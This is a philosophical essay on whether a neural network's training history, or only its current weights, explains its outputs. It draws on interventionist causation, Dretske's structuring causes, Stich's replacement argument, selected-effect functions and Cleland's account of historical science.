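Tossing a coin to choose between two training histories would normally be an intervention on the history. A developer who also installed an output filter whenever the coin came up tails would break the second condition, and one who chose history 1 for networks that would later face harder questions would break the third. In either case, a difference in behaviour might have nothing to do with the training.

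A natural process can be an intervention without human involvement if it meets the three conditions. Woodward admits that the definition uses the idea of a cause and so cannot reduce causation to something simpler. But it is not circular in a damaging way, because we can test whether training affects behaviour without already knowing the answer. We do need to know some other causal facts, such as how the coin affects the training.

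Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, uses this idea to state a minimal condition for causation. X causes Y in given background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changes the value of X would change the value of Y. Where chance plays a part, the intervention must change the probabilities of Y's values. The condition requires only that some change in X affect Y, which is important for training because many changes to a training run, such as removing one duplicate example, might leave a given behaviour unchanged.

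### Changing the history with and without the weights

We can apply this test to the worked example in two ways. In the first, we change the history and let the weights change as a result. Moving from history 2 to history 1 raises the probability of the false answer from 0.24 to 0.73. In the second, we change the history but keep the weights the same. A developer could do this by running either training programme and then overwriting the result with a saved file of weights. The probability is then 0.8 after both histories if the saved weights are type 1, and 0.1 after both if they are type 2.

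The first test measures the *total effect* of the history, which is its effect through all routes. The second measures its *direct effect*, which is the effect that remains when interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. The history has a total effect of 0.49 and no direct effect. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward treats total effects, direct effects and effects along a particular path as answers to different causal questions, none of which is *the* question about causation.

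A total effect is enough for explanatory relevance. The minimal condition requires that some intervention on the history would change the behaviour. It doesn't require holding the intermediate steps fixed, and the definition of an intervention explicitly allows variables between the cause and the effect to change. Training affects behaviour through the weights, so holding them fixed disconnects the two. By that standard, a light switch would be irrelevant to a lamp, because flipping the switch does nothing if someone keeps the current in the wire constant.

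The second test is still useful for checking whether the history can affect the behaviour without going through the weights, such as through hidden text that a developer might add to prompts. But whether a cause is direct depends on which variables we include. If we leave the weights out of the causal diagram, the history becomes a direct cause of the behaviour. If we add the scores that the network computes for each possible next word, the weights are no longer a direct cause. It would be odd if the training run or the weights stopped explaining the behaviour just because we added a variable to the diagram.

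The first test also distinguishes the training run from the barometer, because moving the mercury by hand has no total effect on the storm. Salmon could not distinguish them using frequencies.

A total effect is sufficient for relevance but not necessary, because a cause's effects along two routes can cancel out. Suppose the developer installs a filter only after history 1, and for networks with type 1 weights it cuts the probability of the false answer from 0.8 to about 0.26. The overall probability after history 1 is then about 0.24, the same as after history 2. The history has no total effect, but it still affects what happens inside the system. Switching the filter off in both cases isolates the path through the weights, and the probability is again 0.73 after history 1 and 0.24 after history 2.

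### Questions about what would have happened

Someone who knows only a network's weights can answer many what-if questions about its behaviour, at least in principle. They can work out what it would have said if the user had worded the question differently, or if someone had set a particular group of weights to zero. But they cannot answer questions like these from the weights alone:

- Would the network have given the false answer if the developer had removed a certain set of articles from the training data?
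- Would it have done so if training had stopped halfway?
- Would the behaviour have appeared if the same examples had come in a different order?
- If another developer followed the same procedure, how likely would the new network be to give the same answer?

The first three are about the behaviour of this network under different training. They require an account of both how the training affects the weights and how the weights affect the behaviour. The fourth is about other networks, so a defender of the screening-off argument could fairly say that it concerns a different thing to be explained.

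Training records do not explain a model's behaviour by themselves, however. Woodward (in the 2018 paper) insists that an explanation must show how the effect depends on its causes, and that being able to derive the dependence in principle is not enough. Richard Feynman helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, but said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. The explanation came when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed what superconductivity depends on. By the same standard, neither "it learned that in training" nor a file of a billion weights explains much about a model's behaviour until someone shows which changes to the training or the weights would have altered it.

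### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward developed his own version of screening off, which he calls *conditional irrelevance*, to explain why scientists can so often ignore fine detail. One of his examples is a pigeon that a trainer has taught to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. Once we know that a target is red, it doesn't matter whether it is scarlet or maroon. Another example is a gas. Its pressure depends on how its molecules move, but once we fix the temperature and volume, almost none of the remaining detail about the molecules matters.

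A set of variables Y is irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on another set X, when three things are true:

1. X is unconditionally relevant to E, meaning that some interventions on X would change E.
2. Y is also unconditionally relevant to E.
3. If interventions fix the values of X, further interventions on Y that are consistent with those values would not change E.

In the worked example, X is the type of weights, Y is the history and E is the false answer. All three conditions hold, so the history is conditionally irrelevant to the false answer, given the weights.

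The second condition keeps this from being a victory for the screening-off argument, because it means that a variable can be conditionally irrelevant only if it matters in the first place. The spell on the table salt doesn't qualify because it never affected the dissolving, and neither does the barometer, because no intervention on it would affect the storm. A referee suggested to Woodward that a variable with no relevance at all should count as a special case, as it does in probability theory. Woodward preferred to keep the condition because he wanted to pick out variables whose relevance others fully absorb. His *Downward Causation and Levels* illustrates the point with the forces inside an atomic nucleus. Chemists can ignore those forces once they know a few facts such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, but if the forces had been sufficiently different, there would be no stable atoms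 for chemists to study.

Conditional irrelevance also depends on which effect we want to explain. Given the weights, the history is irrelevant to whether this network gives the false answer, but it may still be relevant to other effects, such as the developer's electricity bill or whether the network's training broke a licence agreement.

Finally, Woodward says only that an explanation in terms of X is no worse than one in terms of Y, not that it is better. We may explain the pigeon's pecking by saying that the target was red, without giving the exact shade. But a full list of shades that says which ones make the pigeon peck captures the same pattern of dependence and would explain the pecking just as well. His condition lets us leave details out but doesn't require us to. The screening-off argument concludes that the history does *not* explain the effect, so it needs a condition that forbids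 citing the history.

### From fine detail to earlier causes

Woodward wrote his definition for coarse and fine descriptions of a thing, such as "red" and "scarlet". The weights and the training run are not two descriptions of one thing, because the weights result from the run. The three conditions do not exclude such a case, and the worked example satisfies them. We still need to check whether the permission to leave things out also applies here.

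Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, provides a link between the two cases. She asks why biologists can mostly ignore quantum physics even though everything they study is made of matter that obeys it. Let A be a large-scale fact, such as a kettle's boiling, let B be another, such as the water's being at 100°C, and let b be the detailed motion of the water molecules. The detail is relevant by itself, because

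P(A | b) > P(A).

But once we take the temperature into account it adds nothing:

P(A | B and b) = P(A | B).

Robertson then says that A is autonomous from b given B. She compares this with the causal Markov condition, in that temperature screens off molecular detail just as a near cause screens off a distant one.

Robertson's main claim is that such autonomy can be partial. She thinks lower-level facts matter to a science like biology but stop mattering once we know certain other facts. Philosophers have tended to assume, wrongly in her view, that lower-level facts are either completely irrelevant to such a science or essential despite appearances, so that the biologists' independence is an illusion. The second equation may also hold only approximately. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off, patterns called gliders travel diagonally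 at a steady speed. Their current position is enough to predict where they will be later, except in the unusual cases where debris from elsewhere on the grid drifts into them.

Robertson's framework suits neural networks well, because many different sets of numbers count as "type 1 weights". If history 1 tended to produce slightly more error-prone networks within that type, we could still learn a little from the history about the behaviour of a network that we knew to be type 1. Whether the history is worth including would depend on what we want to do, as Robertson says of approximations generally.

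However, Robertson states her conditions in terms of probability, while Woodward states his in terms of interventions. This causes no problem for her own examples, because the detailed facts determine the large-scale ones. But if we extend her conditions to causes at different times, the barometer satisfies them as fully as the training run does, even though the barometer is only a symptom. We need Woodward's version to apply conditional irrelevance to histories and states and still distinguish causes from symptoms.

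Even in that version, the permission to leave things out only partly carries over. Replacing "scarlet" with "red" loses no information about what would make the pigeon peck. We can still work out what would have happened with a maroon target, because we know that maroon is a shade of red. But if we replace the training run with the weights, we lose information about what would have happened with different training data. We can't infer from the meaning of "type 1 weights" which weights that data would have produced. We would have to retrain the network or have a theory of how training works.

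The third condition also works differently in the two cases. A target can't stay red while its shade changes to blue, so we consider only changes that keep it red, such as from scarlet to maroon, and these don't break any connection. A developer can combine any training history with any weights by overwriting the file, but doing so breaks the causal link between the training and the weights.

So if we want to know how the network turns a question into an answer, an explanation that cites only the weights is no worse for omitting the training. It is worse if we also want to know what the answer depended on. Woodward's own standard is that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully displays the ways in which the effect depends on other things. (He uses this standard to reformulate proportionality.)

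### When we already know the weights

A defender of the screening-off argument can accept nearly all of this and still object that the question was why this network gave this answer. Given the weights, the probability of that answer is 0.8 whatever the training was, so on this view facts about the training add nothing to the explanation. They may help explain why the weights are as they are, or why similar networks behave as they do, but those are separate questions.

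Part of Woodward's own reasoning supports this objection. Laura Franklin-Hall, a critic of his theory, argued that by his standard a large-scale explanation is always worse than a detailed physical one, because it leaves out features the effect depends on. Woodward replied that we should read "depends" conditionally. Given the temperature, the pressure of a gas does not depend on further details about its molecules, so a physicist who omits them leaves out nothing that matters. The defender can likewise say that, given the weights, the behaviour does not depend on the training run.

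The reply works for the gas because the temperature summarises the molecular motion. Changing how the molecules move affects the pressure by changing the temperature, and anyone who has the physicist's explanation already knows what a change in temperature would do. The weights do not summarise the training run in this way. The run produced them, but many other runs could have produced the same weights. It may be true that this network would probably not have given this answer if the developer had left out those articles, but someone who knows only the weights cannot tell whether it is.

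The defender can point to a real asymmetry. The weights make a difference whether or not we fix the history, while the history makes a difference only if we let the weights vary. This would settle the question if a cause had to affect an outcome directly in order to explain it. But the weights have no direct effect on the answer either once we fix the scores for the next word, so by that requirement the defender couldn't use the weights to explain the answer. The requirement would also rule out many ordinary explanations. Smoking leads to lung cancer by damaging cells. If two people had exactly the same damage, it might make no difference whether one of them got it from cigarettes, but few people would conclude that smoking doesn't explain a smoker's cancer.

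The defender's point about how the network computed its answer is sound but limited. The history can still be part of a correct explanation of why the network gave that answer.

### Near and distant causes as compatible explanations

In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) reached a similar view about near and distant causes while discussing a different problem. Hilary Putnam had asked why a cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. He thought the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of every particle in the peg and the board is either no explanation or a "terrible" one. If the particles had been different but the sizes and shapes the same, the peg would still have fit through only the square hole.

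Sober noticed that the same reasoning would apply to causal chains. Suppose a distant cause is enough, but not required, to produce a near cause, and affects the outcome only through it. If the distant cause had been absent but the near one present, the outcome would still have occurred. Putnam's argument would then imply that the distant cause explains nothing or is a terrible explanation. Sober rejected the argument for this reason, since there can surely be a point in tracing an effect further into the past. He added that describing nearer causes does not automatically make an explanation more powerful.

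He gave little argument for that judgement about distant causes, and someone who already believes that near causes displace distant ones could disagree. But he also suggested why people think they must choose between near and distant causes. When deciding what to believe, we compare rival hypotheses and often accept the one that best explains the evidence. "The developer trained the network on false articles" and "The network has type 1 weights" can both be true, so they are not rivals. The rival of the first is that the developer did not train it on false articles. If we have good evidence for both statements but discard one because the other is enough to explain the answer, we are applying a rule for choosing beliefs to beliefs we have already justified.

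Sober added that choosing between a more detailed explanation and a more unified one is a matter of taste. That seems too strong if he also means the choice between near and distant causes. An explanation that never mentions certain articles is of little use to someone deciding whether to remove them before the next training run, whatever that person's tastes.

### Which cause people mention

Even if the training and the weights both explain an answer, people usually mention only one. Lewis thought that people who name different causes of a car crash need not disagree about its causal history. One person may blame the bald tyre, another the driver's drunkenness and a third the upbringing that made him reckless. Each picks out the part that matters most for some purpose. Lewis had little interest in how people make this choice, and elsewhere dismissed it as "invidious discrimination".

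In his paper on causal selection, Woodward agrees that choosing which cause to mention differs from judging whether something is a cause, but argues that the choices follow regular patterns. If lightning strikes dry leaves and starts a fire, people tend to name the lightning as the cause, because lightning is rarer than dry leaves. In another example, a secretary's office allows staff but not faculty to take pens. A staff member and a faculty member each take one, which leaves the secretary without a pen to write down an important message. People blame the faculty member more, although both contributed equally.

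Thomas Icard and colleagues proposed a measure in 2017 that predicts this pattern. It takes the probability that removing a cause would prevent the effect, weighted by how often the cause is absent, and adds the probability that introducing the cause would produce the effect, weighted by how often it is present. Suppose a fire needs both lightning and dry leaves, which occur independently, with lightning present 10% of the time and dry leaves 90%. Lightning then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and dry leaves score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The leaves' much lower score cannot mean they were irrelevant, because the fire needed both.

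Those experiments used causes that act side by side. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, studied causes that follow one another. In their first experiment, people tended to prefer the more recent cause when every event in the chain was physical. But when the earlier cause was a human action, they traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that action. In a second experiment, people's preferences correlated more closely with how sufficient they judged a cause to be for the outcome than with how much they judged the two to vary together. Judgements of sufficiency accounted for only part of the preference for human actions.

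People did not simply stop at the nearest cause, since it mattered whether the earlier one was a human action. These results suggest that many people would look past a neural network's weights to its training data, which reflects a developer's decisions. But the results concern which explanations people prefer, and preferring one cause does not show that the other is irrelevant.

One reason for citing a particular cause is that it may be the best place to intervene, as Woodward discusses at length. An operator who has to stop a deployed network from giving a false answer today would probably cite something in the weights or the prompt, while a developer preparing to train its successor would cite the data.

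## The view that history explains why the state exists

An operator and a developer who cite different causes of the same false answer may be asking different questions. The operator wants to know how the network produced the answer, while the developer wants to know why the network has weights that produce such answers. Many philosophers and biologists divide explanation this way, using the state to explain the behaviour and the history to explain the state.

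The screening-off argument doesn't seem to undermine the claim that the history explains the state, because the type of weights still depends on the history. Someone who says that the weights screen off the history here too, because type 1 weights are certain to be type 1 whatever the history, would have to accept that the weights explain themselves.

This view is harder to apply to an intermediate state. In the simplest form of training, the weights just before the last step and the last example together determine the final weights, so they screen off everything earlier in the run. If screened-off causes explained nothing, only the last step would explain the final weights. A developer could not explain them by pointing out that the data contained a thousand copies of a false article, because most of those copies came earlier. So anyone who says that the training run explains the weights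 must accept that some screened-off causes still explain their effects. Separating the questions shows how both sides could be right about different things, but it does not refute the argument.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have long separated the questions in a similar way. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. Shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air arrived that day. Mayr called these *proximate* causes. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so over many generations natural selection favoured birds that left in time. Mayr called this an *ultimate* cause, and thought a complete explanation needs both kinds.

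Two years later Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, listed four questions to ask about anything an animal does: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. Biologists usually count mechanism and development as proximate, and survival value and evolution as ultimate.

A training run doesn't fit neatly into either group. It looks like an ultimate cause because it lies in the network's past and explains why the network is built as it is. But it changes a single network over time, as development changes a single animal. This matters because some philosophers think an animal's development helps explain its behaviour but natural selection does not.

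### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske worked out in detail how something in the past could explain present behaviour, mainly in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates Dretske's main distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. It explains why the heater comes on now, but not why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The *structuring cause*, someone connecting the thermostat to the heater, explains that.

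A structuring cause produces a condition that the trigger needs in order to have its effect. When a neural network gives a false answer, the user's question is the trigger, the weights are the condition, and the training run is the structuring cause.

Dretske also used the term "structuring cause" for conditions that exist at the time of the effect. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the structuring causes are "hardware and programming conditions", which are present when the cursor moves. On this usage the weights would themselves be a structuring cause, so only the thermostat version of the distinction supports citing the training.

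When someone raises an arm to switch on a computer, signals in the nerves seem enough to explain why the arm moves, which leaves nothing for the person's beliefs to explain. Dretske addressed this problem by identifying behaviour with a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. On his view, the nerve signals explain why M happened, while the belief helps explain why C causes M and not some other movement.

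Learning provides the structuring cause. Suppose a state in a rat's brain occurs only when a light is on, so the state *indicates* the light. Suppose also that pressing a bar brings food only when the light is on. When the rat presses the bar in the light, the food strengthens the connection between the brain state and the pressing. Eventually the state causes the rat to press, and it does so because of what it indicated during learning. In Dretske's theory, the state now has the function of indicating the light, which makes it a belief that the light is on. If a fault later produces the state in the dark, the belief is false.

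According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (Figdor, 2003), many critics complained that Dretske had explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but not what beliefs contribute to each individual movement. This gap is easier to close for a neural network's training. If we know why the network's weights turn a certain question into a false answer, and that someone asked the question, we have explained a good deal about that particular answer.

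Ludwig raises three more objections. First, we would readily explain the actions of a person who had existed for only five minutes by citing their beliefs, although nothing in such a short life could have connected those beliefs to movements. Second, the belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to do nothing, to return the insult or to plan revenge, so a history that connects it with one movement leaves the others unexplained. Third, C acquires its function only once it already causes M, so its function cannot explain how C came to cause M. C came to cause M because it had indicated the light earlier.

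These objections seriously damage Dretske's theory of belief but do little harm to explanation by history. In the last objection, Ludwig himself uses a past fact to explain why C now causes M.

Jaegwon Kim's objection goes further. He held that an event cannot have two complete and independent explanations. The rat's present wiring is enough to make C cause M, and its muscles respond to the signals that reach them, whatever those signals once indicated. Dretske knew this worry was serious and, in a passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes, described the fear that being a belief is as irrelevant to our actions as being made in Hoboken is to a brick's breaking a window. Ludwig, who credits Kim with the general point, says that asking how the wiring arose does not help. Each reward changed the connections between nerve cells, so there is also a purely neural explanation of why C causes M.

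When a network answers a question, its weights are likewise a complete cause of the answer. But Kim's principle rules out a second explanation only when the two are both complete and independent of each other. The weights depend on the training run that produced them, so the principle allows us to cite both. It is harder to reconcile with explanations that describe the training by its content. A full list of the numerical changes that the articles made to the weights may rule out the explanation that "the articles said the claim was true".

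Ludwig's own solution for beliefs and neurons suggests an answer. A desk's solidity explains why a computer doesn't sink through it, and the electrical forces at the two surfaces explain this in more detail. The explanations are compatible because the forces make the desk solid. Similarly, the articles' content affected the network through the numerical changes.

### Duplicates without a past

Stephen Stich argues that psychology should ignore history. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (Stich, 1978), he imagines a technology that can copy a human being atom for atom. He proposes that a theory explaining behaviour should use only properties that a person would share with any exact copy, meaning those that depend only on the person's present internal physical state. Two people with very different pasts could in principle be exact copies of each other, so the theory should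 not refer to their pasts.

Stich believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem and would say so if asked. A copy of him made this morning would say the same, although it has never tasted any wine. Only Stich remembers the wine, so memory cannot explain both replies. Both *seem* to remember it, and that is enough to explain what they say. Similarly, a student who believes that there is no greatest prime number will write this in an exam whether or not her belief amounts to knowledge, even if the person who told her was guessing.

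Stich later called this the *replacement argument*. If a copy secretly replaced him, it would behave just as he would have, so a science of behaviour can ignore whatever distinguishes him from the copy. He presented the underlying principle as a guide to choosing concepts, and thought the success of theories that conformed to it counted in its favour.

*Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* (Buller 1997) describes a related argument about a person's surroundings. If the surroundings haven't changed the person's internal state, they cannot have affected the person's behaviour. If they have, they affected it only through the internal state, and since the same surroundings can affect different people differently, the internal state, not the surroundings, explains what each person does. The first half of this argument is persuasive, because an event that left no mark on anything that now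 affects a person does not explain what the person does now. The second half is the screening-off argument, and it needs the same premise that screened-off causes don't explain.

In a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has no past, but it walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it never learned them through contact with the things they are about. But the story is awkward for anyone who explains behaviour by learning, because Swampman finds its way to Davidson's house without ever having learned the way. Its brain explains how it does this, just as Davidson's brain would have explained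 how he did.

Examples like these hold the present state fixed, so they do not show what effect a different history would have had by producing a different state. Smoking can explain one person's cancer even if someone else with the same cell damage never smoked. Even Swampman has a very short history that explains its present state, because lightning arranged its atoms.

So Stich's argument gives a good reason to leave history out of a theory of how a brain produces behaviour, but no reason to leave it out of an account of why someone has a brain that produces that behaviour.

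### Functions as selected effects

Exact copies may still differ in what their parts are *for*. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a trait's function by history, as the effect that caused the trait to spread or persist in earlier generations. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise did nothing to help.

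This view depends on the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, which *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) illustrates with a toy. A sieve with round holes sorts a batch of marbles in which all the round ones happen to be red. Only red marbles fall through, so there is selection *of* red marbles. But there is selection *for* roundness, because being round causes a marble to fall through. Likewise, there has been selection of hearts that thump but selection for pumping.

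On this account, Swampman's heart pumps blood but has no function, because it has no ancestors, while a deformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Many philosophers find the account attractive because it explains how an organ can fail to perform its function, which we could not learn from a list of what the organ does now.

Buller uses an example to show how little such a difference may explain. Real chameleons change colour and so avoid predators. He imagines chameleons with exactly the same anatomy that have no predators, but whose prey comes close only when it cannot see them. Their colour change saves them from starving. If we put one of each kind on the same leaf, both turn the same green.

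Millikan counts avoiding predators as a function of the mechanism that changes a real chameleon's colour. Buller accepts her historical account of functions but thinks the mechanism itself only has the function of moving pigment in response to light at the skin. When no predator comes, the colour change doesn't save the chameleon from anything, but no part of the chameleon needs repair. The mechanism doesn't detect predators, or even the background, since a patch of skin turns pale when it is covered.

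Buller applies the same test to certain bacteria that oxygen kills. In the Northern Hemisphere, a chain of magnetic particles inside the cell points it north and downwards, towards water without oxygen. If someone moves such a bacterium to the Southern Hemisphere, the chain points it upwards and it dies. For Millikan, the chain's function is to steer the bacterium to oxygen-free water, so the chain has failed. For Buller, its function is to line the cell up with the strongest magnetic pull, so the chain has worked and only the surroundings were wrong. Millikan and Buller disagree about the function but would predict the same movements.

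A difference in function between exact copies therefore cannot explain how either of them behaves in a given situation, but it can show what the spread of a trait depended on. Without predators, colour change would not have spread among the real chameleons, at least not for the reason it did, whereas the imaginary ones never needed predators. Buller accepts this, and holds that to give the function of the colour change is just to say why selection favoured the mechanism that produces it.

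### Whether selection explains an individual's traits

Buller also denies that selection is even a distant cause of what a particular animal does. He was taking sides in a dispute that Sober began in 1984. Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why all the children in the room read at that level, but it doesn't explain why a particular child, Sam, can, because he could already do so before he was admitted. Sober argued that natural selection works the same way. It explains why a trait is common in a population, while inheritance and development explain why a particular organism has it.

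If Sober is right, the theory of evolution explains less about individuals than most people assume. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) points out that development alone does not seem to explain why a particular organism is so well suited to its environment, yet on Sober's view evolution would not explain it either.

Neander replied that selection not only sorts but also affects which new traits can arise. Buller sets out her argument with a simple species in which each organism has one parent. Its members once had the genes A1, B1 and C1, and now have A2, B2 and C2, which together produce some trait. Selection spread each of the three mutations through the population before the next occurred.

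Suppose each mutation happens in one birth in a million, independently of the others. Once everyone has A2, B2 and C1, each birth has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the set. If everyone still had A2, B1 and C1, two mutations would have to happen in the same birth, and the chance would be one in a trillion. By spreading B2, selection made the full set a million times more likely to appear at any given birth. Neander concluded that selection is one of the causes of the trait in every organism that inherits the set.

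Buller answers that selection made it more likely that *some* organism would have the full set, but not that it would be Z, the first to have it. To explain Z's genes, he says, we need only cite its parent's genes and the last mutation. But selection is part of why organisms like Z's parent were common. To say that we needn't cite selection because we can cite the parent's genes is to assume once more that a nearer cause displaces an earlier one, so Buller needs a separate reason for leaving selection out.

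Sober claims, as Helgeson (2013) puts it in *What selection can and cannot explain*, that selection cannot explain why a particular organism has its traits rather than different ones. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, argues that the contrast in this wording settles the matter. Asking why a certain moth is dark rather than pale assumes that the moth exists. If selection had favoured pale moths, its dark parents might have died before breeding, and it would never have existed. If they had survived to breed, it would still have been dark, so in neither case would the same moth have been pale.

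This argument relies on *origin essentialism*, the view that an organism could not have had different parents. Neander and Mohan Matthen reject it as an assumption about natural selection. They think that if selection had favoured pale moths, this moth might have had pale parents. Witteveen replies that they would need to say what makes a moth with different parents the same moth, and show that a change in selection would cause it to have those parents. He finds no theory that does either.

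In *The negative view of natural selection*, Birch (2012) accepts origin essentialism but argues that Sober's defenders use a faulty test. Under this test, C rather than C* explains E rather than E* only if E* would have happened with C*. Witteveen discusses Birch's example of a train from London to Paris that cannot run because the drivers are on strike and there are leaves on the track. Either cause alone would have kept you in London, so neither passes the test, although both seem to explain why you are not in Paris.

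Birch thinks the same happens with moths. If selection against pale moths is strong enough, parents with genes for paleness would have died young and had no offspring. The test then implies that the parents' genes do not explain why their offspring is dark, which is absurd. Witteveen answers that we should consider only cases in which the offspring exists, and in those cases the parents' genes do determine its colour. The train example may still show that the test is faulty, but it doesn't show that selection explains the moth's colour, because a change in selection affects only whether the moth exists, even if we remove every other cause that might hide selection's influence.

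Witteveen's defence of Sober's view is weaker in a case that Tim Lewens described. Suppose a trait develops properly only when enough of an organism's neighbours also have it, and selection keeps their number high. Under different selection, the same organism would have developed differently. Witteveen says that this is a developmental explanation with selection as one component, so it doesn't threaten Sober's view. But by the test he defends, selection does help to explain the organism's trait, even if we call the explanation developmental.

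Witteveen's argument works in ordinary cases for the question he asks. But people who wonder why the moth on a tree trunk is dark may want to know why there is a dark moth on the trunk rather than a pale one. That question doesn't assume that this particular moth exists, and selection is a large part of the answer. In the same sense, the classroom rule explains why the child in the front seat can read, if we mean whichever child is sitting there.

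Ordinary training avoids most of this dispute. It changes the weights of a single network step by step rather than choosing among finished networks, and different data would have given that same network different weights. Training therefore explains a network's traits even under Sober's strict contrast, as development does for an organism. Buller likewise holds that development can be a structuring cause in Dretske's sense, although selection cannot. Selection does occur when a developer trains twenty networks and releases the most accurate one. It explains why the developer released an accurate network, but not why that particular network is accurate.

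### Two networks with the same weights

Different training runs can produce identical weights. In the simplest form of training, an example with zero gradient changes nothing, so two runs that differ only by that example end with the same weights. A developer can also copy trained weights into an untrained network. A true network equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights. For a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of a match is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion.

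Suppose that network A had history 1 in the worked example and network B had history 2, and that both ended up with exactly the same type 1 weights. Someone asks both the same question, and both give the false answer, which each had a 0.8 probability of giving. If we change the question, set some of the weights to zero or train both networks further in the same way, every result again has the same probability for both.

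According to Salmon's 1971 rule, the two answers have the same explanation, which is that networks with type 1 weights give this answer to this question 80% of the time. Stich's principle, if we extend it to networks, implies the same thing. This explanation leaves out nothing about how the networks work, and it would be a mistake to look in the training records for a difference in how they arrived at their answers.

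Under Dretske's distinction, the answers also have the same triggering cause but different structuring causes. A counterfactual account tells us more. With the other kind of training, A's answer would have been much less likely and B's much more likely. We can partly explain A's answer by saying that A had history 1. It would be misleading to explain B's answer by saying that B had history 2, because only one in five networks with that history gets type 1 weights. To explain how B got them, we would need a more detailed record of its training run, which might show that certain examples came in an unlucky order.

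If we extend the selected-effect view of functions from evolution to training, the two networks could also differ in the function of their weights. Suppose the same group of weights produces the false claim in both. Training strengthened the group in A because news articles stated the claim as fact, and in B because a character in a novel believed it. When A repeats the claim to a user, the group is doing what training shaped it to do. When B repeats it to a user, one could call that a malfunction, because the group's function was to continue a story.

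Calling it a malfunction would not help anyone predict what B will say next, but the difference in history matters to a developer who wants to prevent the error in the next network. Removing the articles might have prevented it in A, and marking the novel as fiction might have prevented it in B. The two networks have identical weights, so someone who has only the weights cannot tell which change to make.

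## How historical scientists use traces as evidence of the past

To find out which training run produced one of these two networks, a developer must look beyond its weights, perhaps to old log files or a saved copy of the data. Geologists, palaeontologists and evolutionary biologists are usually in a similar position. They want to learn about the past, and their evidence is the present state of the world.

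This work is still useful even if the screening-off argument is correct. The argument concludes that a history does not explain some later effect, but a geologist who asks whether an asteroid hit the Earth is asking about the history itself. The Earth's present state may screen off the impact from everything that happens tomorrow and still be evidence that the impact occurred, just as type 1 weights in the worked example are evidence of history 1.

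Knowing the past can also help scientists predict what they will find in the present, because they never know the whole present state. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, describes how Princeton physicists worked out in the mid-1960s that if the universe began in a big bang, faint microwave radiation should reach us from every direction. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson then discovered this radiation, which had already been reaching Earth.

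### Why the past is easier to infer than the future

David Lewis noticed that events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them. When a baseball breaks a bedroom window, it scatters glass on both sides of the frame and ends up on the floor. According to Lewis, many small, separate collections of these traces would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that the window broke. In this sense the traces *overdetermine* the event. But one local event seldom determines what will follow. A short circuit burns a house down only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out. Lewis called this difference the *asymmetry of overdetermination*.

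Cleland illustrates this with the difficulty of committing a perfect crime. The criminal has to remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and removing one footprint leaves the others in place. Preventing the crime would have been much easier, since the criminal only had to refrain from firing the gun.

The traces overdetermine the event only as evidence, not as causes, since broken glass doesn't cause a window to break. Several causes can each be enough to produce one effect, as when a firing squad puts several bullets through a prisoner's heart, but such cases are rare.

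Physicists disagree about where the asymmetry comes from. Cleland points to two well-established facts. One is the second law of thermodynamics: physical systems tend to become less ordered, so broken windows do not reassemble themselves. The other is that waves spread outwards from their source. If someone drops a stone into a still pool, an observer can work out where it went in from a small stretch of the ripples, but cancelling the ripples would take separate actions all over the surface.

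Lewis's word "enough" is too strong, because somebody could have scattered the glass without breaking a window. Lewis replied that faking an event normally leaves traces of its own. But then the glass is not enough by itself, because we also need to know that those other traces are missing. Cleland allows that the thesis may hold only probabilistically, with a few traces making an event very likely. Her argument requires only this weaker version, though she does not work it out in detail.

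### Cleland's defence of historical science

Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote in 2000 that historical hypotheses "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". Cleland replies that experimenters and historical scientists work from opposite sides of the asymmetry, and that neither group is more rational than the other.

An experimenter who wants to establish a regularity brings about some condition and sees what follows. A local condition rarely determines the outcome by itself, so something else may have produced the expected result or prevented it. The experimenter therefore repeats the test many times, changing other factors and eventually removing the condition. Historical scientists can't rerun the past, but they don't need to if it left plenty of traces.

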